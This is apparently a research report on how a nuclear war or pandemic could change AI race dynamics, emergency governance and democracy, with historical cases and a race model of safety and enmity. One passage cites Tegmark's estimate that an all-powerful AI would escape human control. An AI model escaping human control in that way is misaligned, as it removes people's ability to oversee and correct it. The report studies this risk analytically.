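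The theory does not address whether the threat is real, and the hostile state may well be close to finishing. But ordinary argument tends to stop once the audience agrees. A member who asks how likely the attack is, or whether an untested AI might be worse, then seems to be risking the nation's survival. Wæver generally thought it better to return such issues to normal politics.

The same kind of speech could also make a government more careful. If the president named AI itself as the threat, parliament might let her close data centres by decree. Securitization makes drastic action easier, but whether that action is cautious depends on what the speaker says is in danger and what threatens it.

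*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to AI and argues that audiences accept alarming claims more readily when their own experience doesn't contradict them. People who use a commercial chatbot every day can judge it for themselves, but hardly anyone can check a claim about a secret military system. The paper also expects officials to succeed more often with such claims as AI comes closer to giving a decisive military advantage, and when states already see one another as rivals. Survivors of a nuclear war would have plenty of rivalry and, if development had stopped for years, little recent experience of advanced AI.

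Alarm does not determine policy, however. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that similar talk about AI as a threat leads to different measures. China, for example, treats threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with broad regulation centred on the state. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has helped people justify weaker safety thresholds for military AI than governments have long applied to other dangerous systems.

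These arguments are about how officials and companies talk, and nobody has counted how often such talk succeeds. The theory also fits open politics better than secret projects. Roosevelt never asked the full Congress to vote on the atomic bomb, and Attlee kept some of his own ministers out of the decision to build a British one. In such cases the audience is a few officials, who may need little persuading.

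### When all of humanity is under threat

A speaker can also claim to defend more than a nation. Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for such claims, and the political scientist Nathan Sears applied it to dangers that threaten everyone. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. It would cover human-made threats that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction.

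Sears's doctoral dissertation asked why states so rarely act on such threats. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, success or failure depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the great powers decide whether anyone does.

Their governments have strong reasons to fall back on national security. They answer to their own citizens, and their armies and intelligence services exist to protect one country, while no comparable body has the job of protecting humanity. Restraint also puts a country at a disadvantage if its rivals do not show it too. A leader can believe that a weapon endangers everyone and still conclude that the safest course is to have it first, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential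 security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) adds that the strategic habits of rival powers give nuclear deterrence an intellectual justification and hide the alternative of shared security. He thinks this defeats the purpose of national security, since no nation would survive the collapse of civilisation, and he wants the great powers to repair their relations and pursue security together.

Sears's explanation is open to doubt. If success largely means that the great powers agree to act, saying that their agreement causes success explains little. The powers are also rivals so often that almost any failure will have happened during a rivalry. In 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. They had little reason to refuse, because industry could replace the harmful chemicals at a modest cost. The cost of restraint may therefore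 matter as much as relations between the powers.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They find the existing explanations scattered and improvised, partly because scholars have neglected failures. They look for a better explanation in how people think about time, since a warning of extinction implies that humanity's time may run out. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether Sears's proposal would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A state that claimed to speak for all survivors could demand exceptional powers over all of them.

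Gideon Futerman applied Sears's ideas to AI in a July 2024 post titled *Against Aschenbrenner*. He was replying to *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Futerman argued that such a story helps to create the race it describes, because the other side reads it too. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. Either could be right, depending on how large the lead is and how much each side fears the other. The race model below can include both factors.

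### The calculation about the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government taking an enormous risk in an emergency. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat more air until the fire spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

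The physicist Hans Bethe told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had studied the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller was soon convinced, and at Los Alamos he had the physicist Emil Konopinski work it out in more detail. The argument compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. If the air always loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, the burning dies out.

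Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). They called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, whereas bombs heat the air to a few million.

The physicists had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used a deliberately high guess. The 1946 report ended by calling further work highly desirable, because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Scientists at Oak Ridge did not measure the likelihood of fusion until the early 1950s, after the tests had become much larger, and they found it was lower than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody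 told him directly why the data mattered.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. The interview is the source of the story that he had set a limit on the risk and approved the bomb because the odds fell below it. The number varies between retellings. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives about three in one million, while Horgan gives slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

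There may never have been a limit. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that the chance had been zero. He thought Compton kept worrying because he had not seen the calculations. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a limit of three in a million on the chance of killing everyone would have allowed about 6,900 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who counted only people then alive and thought the bomb would shorten the war could have accepted that risk, but it would have been harder to accept for someone who also counted all the people who would never be born.

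The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the calculation itself could also have been wrong. If there was a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake in it, and a one in 1,000 chance that the air would burn given such a mistake, the total risk would have been at least one in 100,000. That is more than three times the supposed limit, even if the calculation put the risk at zero. As evidence that good physicists make such mistakes, Ord cites the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 that contaminated the Japanese fishing crew. The Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of five megatons, but it was three times as large. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add no energy, but it added more than the other form.

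The comparison is a little unfair to the 1942 calculation, in which the scientists deliberately exaggerated the reaction that worried them, whereas in 1954 they wrongly left one out. Bethe said that ignition was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities, and later work supports him. But almost nobody outside the project could check his reasoning before the test. Ord thinks that secrecy and the scientists' hopes for the bomb made it harder to judge the danger well, and that a handful of people in one country had no right to decide for everyone whether the checking was thorough enough. He suggests that the project could have asked one group to make the strongest case against the test and a separate team to repeat the analysis. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that the scientists had told any civilian leader about the danger.

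So these people still cared about the risk of ending the world, even in wartime. They calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Compton, if he remembered correctly, preferred a Nazi victory to a global disaster. Some were still uneasy on the day of the test. James Conant recalled that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. But the emergency prevented outside review, which is the usual way to find out whether careful people have made a mistake.

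The story is now often used as a comparison in debates about AI. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the physics after a commenter used the episode as a precedent. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a press report on the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. His own estimate was about 90 percent, but it depends on his assumptions, and other researchers would give very different numbers. Bethe could use well-tested laws about the forces between nuclei, but survivors who wanted to repeat the physicists' precaution with AI would have no comparable laws for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

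### The plutonium injections

The project took much less care with some individuals than with the atmosphere. Thousands of workers were about to handle plutonium, and the project's doctors did not know how much of it the body would keep. In April 1945 they injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital at Oak Ridge with broken bones from a car crash. By July 1947 doctors had injected 17 more patients at hospitals in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton reported that, with one possible exception, nobody had told the patients that they were in an experiment from which they could expect no medical benefit.

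The doctors wanted to set safe exposure limits for workers the war effort needed, and they were willing to put other people at risk without their consent to do it. Only three of the 18 injections took place before Japan surrendered. The other 15 followed in peacetime, after the emergency had created the secrecy, the funding and the habit of not asking for consent. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep documents about human experiments secret because they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Most of the patients' names became public only in the 1990s.

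### Vaccines in less than a year

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years in the 1960s.

Much of the time was saved by spending money earlier. A company normally finishes one trial before it pays for the next, and builds a factory only when it knows that the product works. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion to development, manufacturing and advance orders for several vaccines, so that companies could run trials and build factories at the same time. This put a large amount of public money at risk but added no risk for patients. For example, if a factory costs $500 million and takes six months to build, and one vaccine in five succeeds, building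 factories for five candidates at the start costs $2.5 billion. Of that, $2 billion will probably be wasted, but the successful vaccine will be available six months sooner.

The companies still ran large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 44,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. Of the first 170 to fall ill, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 percent of cases. The American regulator also insisted on about two months of safety data after the last dose, although the White House objected and President Trump had hoped for a vaccine before the November election. In September nine companies publicly promised not to seek approval without results from large trials.

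Some risk remained. Pfizer's trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, and a trial of that size has about a 64 percent chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. Doctors discovered the rare blood clots that followed AstraZeneca's vaccine only after millions of people had received it, but a peacetime trial of the same size would probably have missed them too. The American government also protected the manufacturers from most lawsuits, which left more of the remaining risk with the public.

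Other governments skipped more testing. Russia approved Sputnik V in August 2020, after trials with 76 people, and announced it as the world's first Covid vaccine. China began giving vaccines to selected groups of workers in July, before the large trials had results. Later data, which the Russian government did not have in August, suggested that Sputnik V worked well, though outside scientists questioned some of the figures.

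An earlier American emergency went worse. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at an army base made officials fear a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so Congress accepted the liability, and more than 40 million people had the vaccine. The officials acted in good faith, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccine gave about one in 100,000 recipients Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness.

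The need for public consent explains better than parallel work why the vaccine programme was more open than the Manhattan Project, since both programmes pursued several approaches at once. Ord describes how the Americans pursued every promising route to a bomb at the same time, and had two quite different weapons ready within three days of each other. A vaccine is useless unless people agree to take it, so governments and companies had to earn trust. The first atomic test did not require the consent of people living downwind. In this respect, an AI that a company sells to the public is more like a vaccine, while a secret military system is more like the bomb.

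The stakes were also different. A country that came second in the vaccine race could still buy or copy the winner's product, but in 1942 American scientists believed that coming second to Hitler would be a catastrophe. Comparing the two projects cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having a hated rival, but a model can.

### What rivals know, and how much safety they keep

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score of capability minus safety wins. The model also covers cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. These are closer to the real world, where governments have spies and published results.

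Suppose everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the next one by a margin *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets a rival's success, worth 1 − *e*, with probability *s*. It gives up the chase when the two are equal:

*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D* / *e*

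The size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, that level falls to 0.25. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that a lead allows more safety, and also Futerman's, because a campaign that raises enmity reduces the safety a lead allows.

When each team knows only its own capability, its safety is proportional to that capability, so weaker teams take more risks and a team with no capability takes no precautions. A country that knew a war had left its laboratories in ruins would be in that last position. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when the largest possible capability, *μ*, is 0.5.

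| What teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only their own | 78% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

More information raises the danger in every row below the first. Enmity also raises it in all three cases, but by less when teams know their own strength, because the danger is already so high.

The danger falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. If *μ* is 2 instead of 0.5, two bitter enemies who know nothing about each other take every precaution. If they know everything about each other, the chance of disaster is 42 percent, half what it is when *μ* is 0.5. Covid-19 vaccines resembled this case, since money and good science sped up development more than skipping trials would have, but it is not clear whether AI does.

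*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that closely matched competitors were also especially dangerous in a later model of technology races. In that model, spending on safety can even raise the total risk, because a team that feels safer releases a less mature system sooner. All these models assume that teams calculate correctly and cannot negotiate, and nobody has tested them on a real race between states. They show the direction of a pressure but give little indication of its strength.

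### How enmity reverses a choice

A simpler case, with invented numbers, leaves out the equilibrium and follows one government. The government values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. If it works carefully, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 5 percent risk of causing a disaster. Working hastily raises these figures to 80 percent and 25 percent. If the rival finishes first, the risk of disaster is 25 percent however the government works.

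The value of careful work is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 × (1 − *e*), or 0.85 − 0.375*e*.

The value of hasty work is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 × (1 − *e*), or 0.75 − 0.15*e*.

| Enmity | Careful work | Hasty work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.615 |

Haste becomes the government's better choice once enmity rises above about 0.44. Minding a loss more is enough to make it switch from care to haste, even if it judges the odds correctly and cares as much about disaster as before. The switch raises the world's total chance of disaster from 15 percent to 25 percent, and the government's leaders may know this.

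Believing that a rival is reckless has a similar effect. If the government thought the rival's system carried only a 5 percent risk, it would work carefully until enmity reached about 0.56. If it thought the risk was 50 percent, it would stop being careful at about 0.17. A war that cut off visits, joint research and honest reporting could therefore make countries rush even if they did not hate each other.

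Fear of AI can instead make a government more careful. Enmity is the gap between the value a leader puts on his own country's success and on a rival's, divided by the gap between his own country's success and disaster. Suppose he gives his own country's success 100 points, the rival's 40 and a disaster 0. His enmity is 60/100, or 0.6, and he chooses haste. If a catastrophe makes him see how terrible a disaster is, and he lowers its score to −100, his enmity falls to 60/200, or 0.3, and he chooses care, although his score for the rival's success hasn't changed. But if the rival's bombs caused the catastrophe, he may also lower that score to −40. His enmity is then 140/200, or 0.7, and he chooses haste again. A pandemic that nobody started would be more likely than a war to leave him at 0.3.

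### What could lower enmity after a catastrophe

Exhausted countries sometimes agree to stop competing. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun expensive battleship programmes by the end of the First World War. In 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington that limited the size of their fleets and saved money they all needed. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

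However, exhaustion may reduce the advantage of haste even if rivals remain just as hostile. In the invented case, if haste raised the chance of finishing first from 50 percent to no more than about 63 percent, careful work would be better at any enmity up to 1. A country short of chips and electricity might be in that situation for a while. But the Soviet Union was severely exhausted after its victory in 1945 and still found the resources to build an atomic bomb, because its leaders thought being second was intolerable.

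A shared enemy can bring rivals together, but usually on one subject and for a limited time. The alliance against Hitler broke down within about two years of his death. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox and supplied much of the vaccine, and American experts and money helped eradicate the disease by 1980. Both countries kept building missiles throughout the campaign.

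Covid-19 threatened every country and benefited none, but the American and Chinese governments blamed each other instead of uniting against it. A Pew Research Center survey found that 73 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in the summer of 2020, up from 60 percent a year before. Relations had been getting worse before the pandemic, so the virus does not explain the whole change, but it did not reverse the trend. Even a natural disaster can make people hostile to each other if they can blame someone for how it began or spread.

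Fewer rivals would generally reduce the danger. In the model, adding teams raises it in most cases, and a government with no competitor has no reason to hurry. The closest real example is the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted only four years. The United States began its crash effort on the hydrogen bomb within months of the Soviet test that ended the monopoly, as one would expect if leaders can be only as cautious as their lead allows.

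How much danger governments accept would also depend on which rivals survive. If a nuclear war destroyed most of the countries able to build advanced AI, the two strongest that remained might be the two that had fought it, and each would blame the other for millions of deaths. If the strongest were countries that had stayed out of the war, they would not have that grievance. They would still need to believe that the defeated powers were not rebuilding in secret, and would probably want inspectors there to check.

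## Who would be in power after a nuclear war or severe pandemic?

A catastrophe could affect both which countries survive and who governs them. Governments have planned for this since the early Cold War, and enough of their plans are public to show whom they expected to take charge.

### Plans for governing after a nuclear war

If an American president dies, the vice president takes over. Next in line under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet secretaries, in the order Congress created their departments. All 18 people on the list hold civilian posts. The government built bunkers to keep some leaders alive, including Mount Weather in Virginia for civilian agencies and Raven Rock in Pennsylvania for the armed forces. A shelter for Congress beneath a luxury hotel in West Virginia was secret until a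 newspaper revealed it in 1992.

Soldiers would have had more power in the first hours. From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Air Force always had a command plane in the air, with a general or admiral on board who could take over the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Eisenhower had also given some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system would have left the decision to launch to a few duty officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. These arrangements gave officers control only of weapons. But civilian leaders would also have depended on the armed forces after an attack, because the armed forces would have had many of the working radios and trucks and much of the fuel.

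The civilian side of the American plans was not always democratic. In 1958 Eisenhower secretly chose a group of men, several from business, to run emergency agencies after an attack. Frank Stanton, the president of the television network CBS, would have run communications. A similar plan today might put technology executives in charge of computing, so both companies and generals could gain power.

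*The Armageddon Plan* (2004), by the journalist James Mann, describes secret exercises under President Reagan. Three teams would have left Washington, each with a cabinet member ready to become president and an experienced chief of staff such as Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld. The plan set aside the legal order of succession. One participant told Mann the planners had decided it would be easier to govern without Congress.

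American presidents have also kept draft emergency orders ready to sign since the 1950s. The drafts remain secret, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice found descriptions of early versions in declassified papers. Those versions provided for martial law and for the detention of people on a list of suspected subversives. Whoever controlled the government could also direct private AI companies through the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make firms put government orders first.

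Britain planned for ministers to govern after a nuclear war. The historian Peter Hennessy describes in *The Secret State* how the prime minister and up to 4,000 others would have moved to a disused quarry at Corsham in Wiltshire. The government divided the rest of the country into about a dozen regions, each under a commissioner, usually a minister, in a protected headquarters. A commissioner who lost contact with Corsham would have become the government of his region, with almost unlimited power over people and property. A military commander would have worked beside him, but the commissioner would have been in charge.

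West Germany wrote its plan into its constitution in 1968. If parliament cannot meet during an attack, a committee of 48 takes its place, with two thirds of its members from the lower house and one third from the upper house. The committee may not change the constitution.

In Hawaii, military rule outlasted the emergency that justified it, even though no coup took place. On 7 December 1941, hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the territory's civilian governor handed his powers to the local army commander. Military courts tried civilians, often for minor offences, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that these trials had been unlawful. The danger of an invasion had largely passed by the middle of 1942, but martial law lasted until October 1944. A government that was rebuilding AI laboratories could make many decisions during two extra years of emergency rule.

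Hawaii was also part of an intact country whose courts could eventually overrule the generals. In the invented example at the start of this report, the security bodies' share of power rose from 0.2 to 0.6, and an increase of that size seems plausible after a nuclear war that destroyed a capital, even under a civilian president. American scientists defeated the May-Johnson bill in 1945 through months of open lobbying, which emergency rule might not allow.

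### After a pandemic

A pandemic leaves military and government buildings standing but disrupts contact between people, so governments rely on health ministries to write the rules and on the police to enforce them. During Covid-19, previously little-known health officials decided whether schools and shops could open, while soldiers mostly handled logistics. The US general Gustave Perna organised vaccine deliveries for Operation Warp Speed, and Admiral Henrique Gouveia e Melo ran Portugal's vaccination campaign. Gouveia e Melo became popular enough to stand for president in January 2026, though he lost in the first round.

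Health officials did not keep their new power for long. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting public health authorities, according to Kaiser Health News. Many people blamed health officials for the restrictions, but Covid did not lead to a comparable loss of legal powers for the police.

A much deadlier pandemic might give soldiers more power sooner, because someone would have to guard food stores and keep trucks moving while many workers were ill or afraid to leave home. A government that believed an enemy had released the virus would probably respond as it would to a war, and its health ministry would have to compete with its intelligence services for influence.

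### Do emergency powers weaken democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The length of an emergency matters because this added risk accumulates. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of eroding in a normal year, to use an invented figure, the chance would be 7 percent in a year of emergency, and most democracies would get through that year intact. Over ten years, however, the total chance would be about 52 percent under a state of emergency, compared with 34 percent in normal times.

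The direction of causation is uncertain. A leader who wants to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and a country in political trouble is more likely to need one. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. It covered the same number of countries and the same years but estimated the increase at 59 percent, so the exact figure depends partly on choices in the analysis.

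Storms help with this problem because politicians cannot cause them. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) compared island countries from 1950 to 2020, some of which had regular storms while others, such as Iceland and Singapore, had none. A standard democracy score fell by about 4 percent in the year after a storm. The paper suggests that citizens put up with more government control in return for the relief they need. Its example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, three and a half weeks before a hurricane killed 2,000 people. He organised relief quickly, and congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him sweeping powers. By 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. He was already ambitious, so the hurricane probably sped up a dictatorship he would have tried to build anyway.

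The effect is small, and Rahman and colleagues did not find it in the average coastal or landlocked country. They chose islands because a storm can hit most of a small country at once. A nuclear war or pandemic could also affect a whole country, so islands are a better comparison than, say, the United States after Hurricane Katrina.

Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, which covers 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. After disasters, freedom of expression, the participation of civic groups and some aspects of political competition improved. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, for example, anger at the authorities' incompetence strengthened the opposition to a party that had ruled for decades. But the gains were short-lived, and disasters had no measurable effect on elections. Rydén and colleagues also cite earlier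 work by Rahman that linked disasters to gains in democracy, so the same researcher has found different effects for different kinds of disaster.

State capacity may explain some of the disagreement. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 100 democracies since the 1970s and found that repeated disasters made democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, particularly in states that could not respond well. It attributes the decline mainly to emergency measures that proved hard to reverse. In contrast, Germany's government recovered from early criticism after the 2021 floods and remained stable. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population would overwhelm almost any state, so the results from weak states may be more relevant.

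Disasters don't reliably lead to war either. The tsunami of December 2004 hit two regions with long-running separatist conflicts. In Aceh, Indonesia, the rebels and the government signed a peace agreement in August 2005. In Sri Lanka the two sides quarrelled over aid, and full-scale war resumed in 2006. The political scientist Rune Slettebak reported in 2012 that countries struck by weather disasters were, if anything, less likely to have a civil war.

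### What governments did with their powers during Covid-19

On 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree without a time limit. That spring *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates democracies, classed 48 countries as at high risk of democratic decline. In a later brief, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) tracked how far the emergency measures of 144 countries broke democratic standards, for example by silencing journalists or bypassing parliament.

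| Severity of violations | Countries, April to June 2020 | Countries, April to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

Most governments became less heavy-handed within a year, while the pandemic was still going on, partly because of the courts. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, but the High Court ruled this illegal a month later and parliament resumed. Malawi's courts blocked a lockdown that the president had ordered without consulting lawmakers. In El Salvador, courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions, but he ignored them, and in May 2021 he engineered the removal of the judges. The following year his allies declared a state of emergency to fight gangs and kept renewing it long after the pandemic.

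Elections mostly continued during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without setting a new date.

*Pandemic power grab* (2022) argues that even the damage that did occur was mostly not caused by the pandemic. European democracies' scores barely changed between 2018 and 2021, and the countries that abused their powers during the pandemic were the ones that had censored the media before it. The paper also argues that some of the V-Dem institute's ratings were too harsh. Ukraine, for example, received the worst rating for restricting the media, although the institute itself had noted that emergency measures had not affected media freedom. The paper does blame the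 pandemic for one new danger, that governments could reward their supporters with relief money spent quickly and with little oversight.

This evidence is reassuring about countries that were healthy democracies before the emergency, but less so about others. It is also weak evidence, since Covid-19 killed well under 1 percent of the world's population in its first two years, and courts, newspapers and opposition parties kept working. Governments have also returned power after longer and more violent emergencies. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and its wartime government could direct almost anyone's labour or property. Voters removed Churchill in July 1945, and he left office the day the results came out. New Zealand postponed elections in both world wars and held them later. In India, Indira Gandhi jailed opponents and censored newspapers from 1975, called an election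 in 1977 and lost. In all three countries, though, the state still functioned and voters could reach polling stations.

### How voters reacted to the 1918 influenza

Besides leading to emergency powers, a catastrophe may lead voters to choose different leaders. *Pandemics Change Cities* (Blickle, 2020) found that German cities with more influenza deaths between 1918 and 1920 spent less per person in the following decade and gave extremist parties a larger share of the vote in 1932 and 1933. *The 1918 Influenza Pandemic and the Rise of Italian Fascism* (Galofré-Vilà, McKee and colleagues, 2022) found a similar link between deaths in Italian cities and Fascist votes in 1924. Influenza killed about 500,000 people in Italy. But Mussolini had been prime minister for over a year by the 1924 election, and his supporters attacked opponents during the campaign, so the votes are a poor guide to what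 people wanted.

Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany*, reached a different conclusion with better data. They followed 362 constituencies through 14 elections from 1893 to 1933, so they could check that voting trends before the pandemic were similar in places with many and few influenza deaths. A constituency with high mortality (worse than three quarters of the others) gave left-wing parties 2.1 percentage points more of the vote than one with low mortality (worse than only a quarter). The shift began in January 1919 and lasted until 1933, and extremist parties did not gain. The researchers think that voters had come to see health as the government's job and turned to parties with a record of caring about it.

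The better-designed study found that a pandemic that killed about 0.5 percent of Germans did not push them toward dictatorship. Its explanation is that voters reward whichever parties seem most competent on the problem that hurt them. But if that is right, survivors of a nuclear attack might choose parties known for strong defence, and so put tougher leaders in power through fair elections. Nobody has tested this after a nuclear war.

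### Do ruthless people survive better?

OscarD expects cooperative people to outlast ruthless ones over several years, even if looters do better at first. Disaster research mostly supports this confidence in cooperation. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli spent decades studying how people behave after earthquakes, floods and explosions. He found that panic and looting were much rarer than officials and journalists expected, and that most survivors started helping one another before rescuers arrived.

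In *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), Rebecca Solnit argues that the authorities often behave worse than the public in disasters. Caron Chess and Lee Clarke describe this as "elite panic", when officials fear disorder so much that they cause harm. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the mayor authorised troops and police to shoot looters. Soldiers forced people to leave homes they could have saved from the fires, and started new fires with explosives. After Hurricane Katrina, police officers in New Orleans shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. If Solnit is right, survivors could be kind and cooperative and still live under harsh emergency rule because their leaders expected disorder.

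Quarantelli warned against applying his findings to the worst cases. He distinguished ordinary disasters from catastrophes, in which most of a community's buildings are damaged, local officials cannot work, and neighbouring towns cannot help because they have been hit too. He accepted that looting was widespread after Hurricane Hugo hit the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989. Inequality and crime were already high there, and the police largely failed. People usually expect help to come, which makes it easier to share food, so they might behave differently if they knew that nobody was coming.

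Shipwrecks give some idea of who survives when there is no time and no help. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixon (2012) studied 18 maritime disasters over three centuries, involving more than 15,000 people. About 61 percent of the crew survived, compared with 37 percent of male passengers, 27 percent of women and 15 percent of children. Knowing the ship, being strong and getting to a lifeboat early evidently mattered more than the rule of women and children first. The comparison is limited because a ship sinks in hours, while a country would have to feed itself for years after a catastrophe.

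An invented example shows how both views can be right. Two towns have 100 people each. In the first, 80 people are cooperative and 20 are ruthless, and in the second the numbers are reversed. In each town, the ruthless people do better than the cooperative ones, but the mostly cooperative town does better overall.

| | Cooperative people who survive | Ruthless people who survive |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
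| Second town | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both towns | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Cooperative people rise from half of the population before the catastrophe to 60 percent afterwards, even though ruthless people were more likely to survive in each town. The cooperative share would fall instead if the towns were more alike, or if the second town robbed the first.

Decisions about AI would also depend on who led the towns, not on the average resident. If ruthless people tend to become leaders, cooperative survivors might end up with ruthless governments. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a review of research on societal collapse, reports that more participatory societies have tended to recover better from major catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. This gives some hope that cooperative governments would do better over a long recovery, but little evidence about the first few years.

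### Which democracies would be left

OscarD argues, based on geography, that democracy could survive a nuclear winter. Countries in the southern hemisphere are further from likely targets and would have less soot overhead. The ocean keeps coasts warmer, and countries that normally export food have more to spare. OscarD relied partly on answers from AI chatbots, but also cites a study that names Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient island nations.

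Some of these countries are less safe than they look. Australia hosts Pine Gap, an American intelligence base that an enemy might well attack. Argentina and Chile are democracies now, but both had military dictatorships within living memory. Still, Australia and New Zealand are among the world's oldest democracies, and their governments would probably survive a war in the northern hemisphere with their laws and parliaments intact.

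However, they would have little to build advanced AI with. The most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. If AI development resumed within a few years, the decisions would be made by whoever had the surviving data centres and skilled engineers, most of whom are in the United States and China. Australia's democracy would matter more if the interruption lasted several generations and Australia had become a leading power by then.

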